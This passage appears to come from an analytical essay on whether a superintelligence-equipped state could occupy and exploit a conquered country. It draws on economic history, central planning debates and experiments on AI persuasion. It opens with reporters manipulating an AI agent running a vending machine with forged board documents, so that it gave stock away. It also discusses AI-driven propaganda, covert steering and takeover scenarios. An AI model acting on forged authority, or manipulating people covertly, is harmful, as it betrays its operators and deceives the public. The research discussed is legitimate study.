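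In Anthropic's vending machine trials, the nearest thing to a hostile public was the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, which took in a machine late in 2025. Reporters trying to break the system persuaded the agent running it to give the stock away, and it ordered a PlayStation and a live fish. When Seymour Cash, the agent acting as chief executive, tried to restore order, one reporter produced forged documents in which the company's board suspended the chief executive's authority. The agents accepted them and made everything free again. The losses came to hundreds of dollars. Newer models would be harder to fool, but the reporters risked nothing, had a few weeks and competed only with one another. People under occupation would have stronger motives and years to practise, though they would also face punishment if they failed.

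An occupied people can also attack the information its administrators depend on. The Netherlands had an excellent population register when Germany invaded in 1940, and the occupiers used it to find Jews and conscript workers. On 27 March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance disguised as policemen entered the Amsterdam registry and set off explosives, destroying about 15 per cent of its records. The Germans shot most of the group. Elsewhere, some Dutch officials quietly supplied false papers or removed cards from the registers, which was harder to detect than an attack.

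A digital register with copies in another country would have survived the explosion, but so would its false entries. An AI system could look for them by comparing the register with ration claims, school rolls, medical files and telephone records. Forgers would then have to make their false entries match all of these records, which would be much harder than altering a single card, unless the officials who kept the other records were also helping them.

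## Running an economy and profiting from conquest

A conqueror with accurate registers can find every worker and taxpayer in a country. He profits from them only if they produce more than they need to live on, and if taking the surplus costs him less than it is worth. For several decades after 1945, most political scientists thought conquering a modern country would be unprofitable. They expected nationalist workers to strike, sabotage machines and work slowly, and the cost of suppressing them to exceed whatever the occupier took. Stephen Brooks, a political scientist who reviewed the debate, called this the "quagmire" view.

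### Liberman's evidence that conquest can pay

Another political scientist, Peter Liberman, made the main challenge to that view in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He studied five occupations of industrial societies: Belgium and Luxembourg under Germany in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland under French and Belgian troops in 1923 and 1924, the Japanese empire, Western Europe under the Nazis, and Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union. He concluded that a ruthless invader can suppress resistance and make a defeated industrial society work for the invader's benefit. Some occupations did not pay, as in Belgium in the First World War and at first in the Ruhr, and he attributed this to the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness.

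He also thought that economic development made conquered countries easier to exploit. A peasant can live on grain he has hidden, but a factory worker needs wages to eat, so an occupier who controls jobs and rations can make him choose between working and starving.

France under German occupation is the best-measured case. The armistice of June 1940 left a French government at Vichy in charge of economic policy, and Germany charged it 20 million Reichsmarks a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost. Germany set the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by about half, so France owed 400 million francs a day. French negotiators reported that the head of the German economic delegation told them "with that money the Germans will be able to buy the whole of France". The French central bank credited the money to a German account, and the Germans spent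 it on French goods.

*How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) compares these payments with French output, using figures the economic historian Alan Milward published in 1970.

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
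| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The percentages probably overstate the burden, because official output figures missed a large black market and the Germans could not spend all the money at first. But the table leaves out the goods that German troops seized, mostly in 1940. Milward estimated that Germany's revenue from all the occupied countries equalled 40 per cent of what it raised from its own taxpayers, and that France supplied 42 per cent of that occupation revenue. Occhino and colleagues calculated that France's payments were equivalent to a 16 per cent cut in French consumption lasting twenty years.

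Liberman estimated that France supplied about half of the income Germany took from occupied Western Europe, and that the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway gave up larger shares of their own income than France did. His rule of thumb was that a conquered industrial country is worth about half as much to a war effort as a committed ally. French output shrank during the occupation, but he attributed the fall to shortages of raw materials rather than to resistance.

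Extraction on this scale needed few Germans because French officials collected the taxes, sold the bonds and enforced the price controls. Germany could profit from this indirect rule only because the French state was still functioning when it surrendered.

### Weaknesses in Liberman's case

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepted that Liberman had refuted the assumption that conquered populations automatically resist, but doubted that his cases were typical. Those cases include only countries that an invader conquered and held well enough to exploit. A population that surrenders quickly is likely to be docile afterwards. France fell in six weeks, and nobody knows how much Germany could have extracted from Britain. The Soviet Union, which the Americans would have had to conquer in 1949, had recently lost tens of millions of people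 without giving in.

Brooks also disputed Liberman's Soviet case, the only one of the five from after 1945. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war but little from its other satellites, and it later subsidised the region. A RAND study put the cost of the Soviet empire in 1980 at up to three per cent of Soviet national output, 64 per cent of which went to Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report to the Soviet premier estimated the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year. Liberman argued that the satellites' armies offset these subsidies. Brooks doubted that those armies would have fought for Moscow, and the Soviet decision to give up control of the region suggests that its leaders had also come to doubt that the armies were worth the subsidies.

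In a review of Liberman's book, *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the historian Alex Danchev objected that Liberman defined profit too narrowly, leaving out the cost of the war that won the territory and of the wars that other states fought to take it back. Germany's gains in France did not save it from defeat, and Danchev concluded that conquest does not pay in the end.

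Danchev's objection applies strongly to the conquerors of the twentieth century but much less to a state with a decisive strategic advantage, which no coalition could punish. For such a state, Liberman's narrow accounts would be nearly complete. The United States was not in that position between 1945 and 1949, because the Soviet Army could still have taken Western Europe in response to an American attack.

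### How bombing reduces the prize

A conqueror can live only off the surplus, the part of a country's output that its people do not need to stay alive and working. Bombing shrinks the surplus by a much larger proportion than it shrinks output. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year and its people need 60, which leaves 40 for the conqueror. If bombs destroy a quarter of its output but kill few people, it produces 75 and still needs almost 60, so only about 15 remain. The Harmon committee's estimates imply a similar imbalance, since the committee expected the Soviet Union to lose about a third of its industrial capacity but less than two per cent of its people.

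The occupier also has to pay for a garrison. A soldier costs his country at least what he would have produced at home. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, American output per head in 1950 was about 3.4 times the Soviet level, and about 40 per cent of Americans had jobs, so an average American worker produced roughly eight times as much as an average Soviet inhabitant. A garrison of 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, the ratio in Malaya, would have cost the Americans output equal to about a sixth of Soviet output. On the invented figures above, that is 17 units a year, which would have left the Americans with a profit of about 23 units on an intact country and a small loss on a bombed one.

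Germany's occupations show the difference between a captured economy and a ruined one. Germany expected Ukraine to supply vast amounts of grain, as well as minerals. Priemel, in *Occupying Ukraine*, found that German plans for exploiting the country were inconsistent, that serious reconstruction started late, and that repression and mass murder were both a means of exploitation and an obstacle to it. Klemann, in *Exploitation and destruction in Nazi-occupied Europe*, calculated that economic hardship killed 6.7 per cent of the pre-war population in Poland, the Baltic states and the occupied Soviet territories, against 0.6 per cent in occupied Western Europe. By 1945 so many mines, factories and railways in the occupied Soviet territories were ruined that restoring production within a reasonable time seemed impossible. A summary of the French research in The Wilson Quarterly (2008) quotes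 its conclusion that the payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact", which the Soviet state would not have been after an atomic attack on 70 cities.

The American occupations of Germany and Japan after 1945 lost money. The Congressional Research Service put American aid from 1946 to 1952 at $4.3 billion for Germany and $2.2 billion for Japan. The United States wanted allies more than tribute, so these sums do not rule out that it could have extracted some wealth. But bombing had wrecked both countries, so they had little to give at first, and their occupiers had to feed them.

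An AI-equipped power that could disarm a country without destroying it, as in Bostrom's thought experiment, would capture the country's economic surplus intact. This is one of the clearest differences between superintelligence and atomic weapons, because it does not depend on the AI system being able to govern.

### Seizing an economy that depends on knowledge

Even an intact country may be worth less to a conqueror now than in 1940. Brooks argued that production in the richest countries had changed in ways that reduce the gains from conquest even if nobody resists.

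One change is that economies now depend more on knowledge and less on land and machinery. In 1945 the Soviet Union could dismantle German factories and ship them east. A conqueror can move a few scientists, but not a whole skilled workforce, and modern machines lose much of their value without the people trained to run them. New products also need investors willing to risk money on ideas that may fail. An occupier cannot credibly promise not to confiscate the proceeds, because no court or electorate in the conquered country can hold him to it, so private investors stop investing. Finally, mental work is hard to monitor. A foreman can count the bricks a prisoner lays, but he cannot easily tell whether an engineer is thinking about the problem he was assigned.

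Firms also began to spread production of a single product over many countries. In Brooks's example, a conqueror captures a factory that makes car transmissions, but the engines, suspension and body panels come from elsewhere. He then has to build the missing plants, buy the parts abroad or sell transmissions to foreign carmakers, who will look for a safer supplier. Semiconductors are an extreme case today. The most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, but they depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and on chemicals from Japan. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had ways to disable the machines remotely if China invaded.

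Money is even easier to move out of reach. By the time Iraqi troops searched the banks of Kuwait City in August 1990, the deposits had been transferred out electronically.

Brooks admitted that none of these arguments is decisive alone, and he built them mainly by deduction, because nobody had conquered an advanced economy since 1945. They also apply only to some countries. Brooks's *Introduction to Producing Security* (2007) concludes that dispersed production promotes peace among the great powers but has a net negative effect on security among developing countries. A country whose wealth consists of copper or oil is still worth seizing, because the deposits stay in place after a conquest.

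A superintelligence would weaken several of Brooks's arguments. If AI systems had the engineers' skills, a conqueror could supply his own engineers by copying software, and he could fund research without having to reassure private investors. Dispersed production would be harder to overcome, since a conqueror who knew how to build a lithography machine would still need to get one. But the AI systems that made a captured knowledge economy easier to run would also reduce the reason to capture it, by making its workforce less valuable. A conqueror who already has a million competent engineers gains little by capturing 10,000 more.

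### Whether a central planner could run a seized economy

The simplest way to exploit a conquered economy is to leave its firms alone and take a share through the tax system, as Germany did in France. A conqueror who wants the country to produce different things, such as robots instead of cars, has to direct the economy, and economists have argued for a century about whether anyone can do that.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the argument in 1920. He claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally, because if it owned all the factories and land, nobody would trade them, they would have no prices, and planners could not compare the cost of one method with another. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. A central board would announce a price for each material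 and machine. Every manager would follow two rules:

1. choose the method with the lowest average cost at the announced prices;
2. expand output until producing one more unit costs as much as its price.

If managers then wanted 120 tonnes of copper and the mines offered 100, the board would raise the price, and if copper piled up in warehouses, the board would lower it. Lange thought markets already set prices this way.

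Friedrich Hayek, Mises's former student, made his best-known argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if planners had all the facts, but nobody ever does. Much of what matters is knowledge of a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among many people, who often could not write it down. Prices let people use it without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users economise on tin without learning why.

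Lange returned to the question in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), published after his death. He wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market looked like a slow, old-fashioned calculating machine. Solving the equations addresses only the part of the problem that Hayek had set aside.

Even the calculation was harder than Lange thought. The statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in 2012 that with the standard methods for solving such planning problems, the number of steps grows with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of variables. Planning a million goods instead of a thousand therefore takes about 30 billion times as much work. Shortcuts reduce this, because most products need only a few inputs and a good plan need not be perfect. A superintelligence with very large computers could probably manage the calculation, so the main objection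 to planning is now the difficulty of getting the facts.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued that AI can turn the knowledge in workers' heads into something an owner can store and copy, and can process far more of it in one place. Both changes would favour central control, although the paper is mainly about the ownership of firms. There is some evidence that AI can capture workers' knowledge. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant trained on past conversations. The agents resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled agents resolved 34 per cent more, while the most experienced gained little. The assistant had apparently learned habits from the best agents that were not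 written in any manual.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, reached the opposite conclusion in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020). People change their behaviour when the rules change, so data gathered under one system are a poor guide to another. People also have reasons to report falsely when they know a planner will act on what they report. Soviet factory managers hid spare capacity because a good year led to a higher target the next year. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela added in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023) that some of the knowledge a planner needs, such as what a spare warehouse is worth, does not exist until people trade.

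These objections are stronger for an occupied country. Its managers have patriotic as well as selfish reasons to mislead the planner, whereas the customer-support agents were not trying to keep their best phrases from the machine. Seizure also makes the planner's records out of date.

The conqueror's task is easier than Lange's in two ways. First, he does not have to satisfy consumers. In 1942 and 1943 the United States allocated steel, copper and aluminium centrally under the Controlled Materials Plan, and this worked tolerably well because the government knew it wanted ships, tanks and aircraft. A conqueror who only wants more steel faces a similar problem. Second, he could put an AI system in each plant, with direct access to local facts, and let these systems bargain with one another. That would be a market without human traders, and Hayek's argument does not rule it out. It would require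 AI systems that can do a manager's job and stay loyal, which the systems that have run shops and offices so far do not reliably do.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state with a superintelligence might not need other countries' factories if it could multiply its own. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an Oxford research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, described three stages in which this might happen. First, AI systems would direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar thought could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Then robots would replace the workers and build more robots and factories, and the total stock of both could double about once a year with existing physical technology. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

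Davidson took up the international consequences in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). The arithmetic is simple. Let s be the leading country's share of world output, g its growth rate and r the growth rate of everyone else. The leader passes half of world output after

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / (ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + r)) years.

A country that produces 25 per cent of world output and grows at 20 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grows at 3 per cent, can reach half of world output in 7.2 years without going to war. To do this it has to triple its output relative to the rest, and that ratio grows by a factor of 1.2/1.03, or about 1.165, each year. Its share reaches 61 per cent after ten years and 88 per cent after twenty.

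The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Leader's starting share | Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years until the leader passes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 3% | 7.2 |
| 15% | 20% | 3% | 11.4 |
| 25% | 20% | 10% | 12.6 |
| 25% | 10% | 3% | 16.7 |
| 25% | 3%, rising by one point a year | 3% | about 15 |
| 25% | doubling every year | 3% | 1.7 |

The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, but about 15 per cent after adjusting for price differences between countries. The adjusted figure is probably the better measure of physical production, and by that measure China's economy is larger. No large economy has grown at 20 per cent a year for long. China grew at about 10 per cent a year for three decades, largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

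By Maddison's estimates, the United States produced 27 per cent of world output in 1950, just after its atomic monopoly ended. This was a slightly larger share than the leader has in the example. By 1973 it had fallen to 22 per cent, because Japan and Western Europe were catching up, using American help and technology. The United States led in technology but did not outgrow the rest of the world, because other countries could copy what it did.

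Davidson replies that a fixed delay produces a widening gap when growth keeps accelerating. If two economies each grow at a steady 20 per cent a year and one is a year behind, the leader stays 20 per cent larger. Suppose instead that output is proportional to 1/(T − t), which rises without limit as the date t approaches T, and that the follower travels the same curve a year later. The leader is then 20 per cent larger than the follower five years before T, 50 per cent larger two years before, and three times as large six months before. No real economy could follow such a curve to its end, but a state that followed it for a few years could turn a short lead into a very large one. The follower may shorten the delay by stealing designs or buying robots, and the leader may lengthen it by refusing to sell them.

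A country that outgrew the others would still have some motive to seize resources, because a robot economy needs metals, energy and land, and some of these lie abroad. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, mines more than two-thirds of the world's cobalt. The leader could buy what it needs with a small part of its output, which would usually be cheaper than fighting. If an owner refused to sell, the leader would still want the mine but would not need the miners, because robots could do their work.

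### How fast AI spreads through an economy

All of this assumes that a capable AI system quickly makes a whole economy more productive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed that in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and argued that adoption happens only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to replace the central steam engine and its belts with separate motors, and then redesign buildings, jobs and training around them. They noted that regulators and liability slow adoption further in safety-critical work.

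The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology widely, even when others led in the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain in productivity by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. By this reasoning, a state that builds the first superintelligence could grow more slowly than a rival that uses a slightly worse system throughout its economy.

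Evidence from 2026 shows fast adoption of AI and modest effects. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing Workers for an Uncertain AI Future* (August 2026). McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2026* reported that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

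Software, where AI is most capable, shows the same gap. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI Boosts Worker Productivity* (September 2026), and downloads did not rise to match. Work that AI speeds up still has to pass through steps that AI does not speed up. If a fifth of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can go at most five times faster, even if the rest takes no time. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, argues that essential tasks that are hard to improve may likewise limit the growth of whole economies.

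Physical production has many such tasks. S&P Global has estimated that a new mine takes more than 15 years on average to go from discovery to first output, partly because of permits and lawsuits. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by about nine per cent in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. At that rate it doubles every eight years, compared with one year in Davidson and Hadshar's second stage.

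These figures describe AI systems weaker than superintelligence, working inside firms that people run. A government determined to grow its economy could avoid much of the delay by overriding planning laws and building new robot factories on empty land, where it would have no old workforce to retrain. Chinese officials have already built ordinary factories this way on empty land. Slow adoption by existing firms is therefore better evidence about the next few years than about Davidson and Hadshar's later stages, when the speed of mining, construction and power supply limits growth more. In the table, a leader whose growth rate rises by one percentage point a year needs about 15 years to pass half of world output, twice as long as one that reaches 20 per cent growth at once. Rivals could use the extra time to copy its technology.

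### Rulers who do not need their subjects' work

Olson (1993) explained why a selfish ruler might treat people decently. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves. A bandit who settles down and takes a regular share has a reason to keep the peace and build roads, because his income rises when his subjects produce more. If he takes a third of their output, he gains from building a road whenever it raises output by more than three times its cost. Even the Nazis fed workers in the occupied West much better than people in the occupied East. Klemann noted that hardship also killed few people in Czechoslovakia, although its people were mostly Slavs, and attributed this to the quality of the country's production and its distance from the fighting.

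The incentive weakens as the ruler gets a smaller share of his income from his subjects. Suppose a conquered country produces 100 units a year, of which the conqueror takes 33, and his own economy produces 1,000. A famine that halved the country's output might cost him his whole tribute, which is about three per cent of his income. If his own economy grew to 100,000 units, the same famine would cost him about a thirtieth of one per cent of his income, and he would save the expense of collecting the tribute. A robot economy could make him rich enough to feed everyone at almost no sacrifice. Whether he did would depend on his goodwill or on what the people could do to him if he refused, and they could no longer hurt him by going on strike.

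## Persuading a conquered population

A conqueror needs fewer sentries, auditors and prison guards if the conquered population obeys willingly. Bostrom imagined propaganda so effective that most people in other countries would lay down their arms, and the United States had nothing like it in the 1940s. AI systems can now change someone's opinion in a few minutes of typed conversation. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), researchers have tested this mainly on public policy questions, with participants in Britain and the United States.

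Accepting a foreign ruler is a much bigger step than changing one's mind about rail fares, which a voter can do without losing anything and perhaps without her friends finding out. Someone who accepts an occupier may have to break with relatives, reconsider why her brother died in the war, and risk punishment if the old government returns. She also knows exactly what the speaker wants from her.

But a ruler can manage without people believing in his rule. He may only want them to do certain things, such as hand in rifles or turn up for work, even if they still despise him. Or he may want to stop his opponents from acting together. He can do this by convincing each of them that nobody else would join in, because people who hate the occupier will stay at home if they expect to protest alone.

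### Changing opinions in conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging messages with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

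The experiments also tested what made the models persuasive. Of eight strategies, supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point with every method tested. Having a file on every citizen would therefore do little to help a conqueror persuade them, at least with the methods tried so far, though it would still help his police.

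Later training affected persuasiveness more than size did. The estimated gain from building a model with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. In another test, a small open model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. The second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the result doesn't quite show that a laptop could run a persuader this strong.

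The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Checkers rated 81 per cent of their 466,769 claims as accurate, but the March 2025 GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to argue with facts. The false claims do not seem to explain the gain in persuasion, because a model that the researchers told to make facts up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims so fast.

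The participants had little reason to check what they read about topics like housing policy, but people under occupation can check many of the claims that matter most to them, such as whether the bread ration went up or the prisoners came home. They would soon stop listening to a ruler whose AI system made one false claim in three about such things.

### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled, motivated human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

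| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The rows come from different experiments and statistical models, so small differences between them mean little. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

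The AI systems won by writing more. They averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether the listener thought the other side had lied.

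In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

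A ruler could repeat the conversation. Suppose each one moves opinion by E points and a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next. If the effects add up, the shift just after each conversation settles at E/(1 − r). With E = 12 and r = 0.4, roughly the monthly figures above, a monthly conversation would keep opinion between 8 and 20 points from where it started. With daily conversations, r would be close to one and the formula gives shifts larger than the whole scale, so effects must shrink with repetition, though nobody knows how quickly. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that a short article or video could affect opinions for up to a week, but calculated that an experiment able to detect accumulation would need an unrealistic number of participants.

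AI's clearest advantage over human propagandists is repetition on this scale. The Soviet Union had roughly 178 million people in 1949. A staff of 100,000 fluent Russian speakers, each holding 20 conversations a day, would have needed about three months to talk to each of them once, and the Americans had nothing close to a staff of that size.

### Opinions and actions

Success in changing people's opinions is a poor guide to success in changing their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Arguing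 with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of eight for winning signatures, though it still raised the share who signed by 16 points.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Signing a petition takes little effort and carries almost no risk, while an informer may be killed, so the same pattern may not hold for riskier acts. If it does, an occupier's AI would be better at recruiting the minority who already favour him, as police auxiliaries, officials or informers, than at getting his enemies to cooperate. Even a small minority can give an occupier the names and local knowledge he lacks.

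Some of the best evidence on discouraging collective action comes from China, where the government has long controlled the main channels of communication. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might lead people to gather in the streets, even when the posts supported the government. In 2017 they estimated that people working for the government wrote about 448 million social media posts a year while posing as ordinary users. Most of these posts praised the country or changed the subject, often when protest seemed likely, and few argued with critics.

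A ruler could follow this example without persuading anyone. AI could write such posts far more cheaply and join resisters' online groups posing as sympathisers, until nobody could be sure that a call to strike came from a real person. This seems a more practical use of AI for an occupier than conversion, because it works even on people who hate him. But it works only where people organise online, so it would miss resisters who meet in kitchens and churches.

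### When people distrust the speaker

The people in these experiments had no particular reason to distrust what they were reading. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested what happens when people have such a reason. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy, on issues where earlier research had found people fairly easy to persuade. When participants saw no notice about the chatbot, it moved their opinions by 12.6 points. A label identifying it as an AI made no difference, because nearly everybody had already guessed. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points, and participants argued back more and favoured heavier penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

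Other experiments had similar results. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short warning that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate cut the models' political influence by about half. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of 2,144 Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct one of their mistaken beliefs about economics. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28 per cent. Of those who saw it, 22 per cent reversed their view, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw no message.

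Conspiracy theories are an exception. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers told some participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief in the theory still fell by 9.1 points, and the researchers could not detect any loss of effect. Only forbidding the AI to use evidence clearly weakened it. This may be because the facts about a conspiracy theory mostly favour one side, while a policy has decent arguments on both, so a warned listener can find counterarguments. An occupier's case for his own rule is at best like the case for a policy, with decent arguments against it.

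These experiments only partly measure the distrust an occupier would face. A notice on a screen halved a chatbot's effect on readers, even though its sponsors had done them no harm. Harmon's committee expected American bombs to convince Soviet citizens that their government had been telling the truth about foreign capitalists for 30 years.

Persuasion also depends on how firmly people hold their views. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested AI on the choice of a national leader, which is closer to accepting a ruler than an opinion on housing policy is. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters less than two points towards him. In Canada and Poland, where opinions of the candidates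 were probably less fixed, the shifts were around ten points. Loyalty to one's country against an invader is likely to be harder to change than any of these preferences.

An occupier could try to hide who is speaking. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found that when a chatbot steered people towards particular products, only 22 per cent noticed any bias, and fewer did when it was instructed to be subtle. A conqueror might similarly slip its message into homework help, medical advice or a newspaper that appears to be local. This works only if people do not suspect it. In occupied France, the BBC's French service taught listeners a jingle that ran "Radio Paris lies, Radio Paris is German", which served much the same purpose as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice.

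### Radio under the Nazis

The best-measured case of a dictatorship's propaganda is German radio. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with and without radio reception. Reception depended largely on terrain and distance from a transmitter, so it was close to random. Until 1933 the Weimar government controlled the political news, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the broadcasts, the effect reversed, and radio helped the Nazis in the campaign for the election of 5 March.

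After the Nazis had consolidated their power, radio brought them new party members and encouraged ordinary citizens to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that the broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and backfired where there was little such history. As in the petition experiments, propaganda got people to act on views they already held. This offers a foreign conqueror little, because the Nazis were a German party exploiting German prejudices, whereas he would usually have to work against the strongest sentiments in the country. He might do better in a divided country, where he can present himself as the friend of a minority with old grievances.

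Schools may have more influence than radio. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) used German surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that committed anti-Semites were two to three times as common among people who had grown up under the Nazis as in the population as a whole. The effect had lasted half a century, so a ruler who controls the schools for a generation can apparently change beliefs more durably than any ten-minute conversation has. Here too, though, indoctrination worked best in districts that were anti-Semitic before Nazi rule.

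### Re-educating the Germans

After the war the Americans tried to undo this. Their effort is the closest historical parallel to an occupier persuading a conquered people while controlling every channel of communication. They closed the newspapers in their zone, licensed new ones under editors they had vetted, ran the radio stations and withdrew Nazi schoolbooks. They called the policy re-education, though according to Rosemarie Lazarus the Allies never agreed on explicit plans for it. According to *Problems of Political Reeducation in West Germany, 1945-1960*, the purge of Nazis was meant to be part of this re-education, with the guilty held up as examples of what no German should be again.

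The military government's own opinion polls show how little this achieved at first. Between 1945 and 1947 about half of the Germans in the American zone still thought Nazism was a good idea badly carried out, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945-47)*. In August 1947, 68 per cent of those under 30 held this view, as did half of those in Bavaria, the most sceptical region, according to figures reproduced by German History in Documents and Images. Asked to choose between Nazism and Communism, about 15 per cent preferred Nazism in 1946 and 40 per cent in February 1949. Many of the 40 per cent were presumably reacting to events in the Soviet zone, so their answers reflect fear of Communism as well as nostalgia for Nazism.

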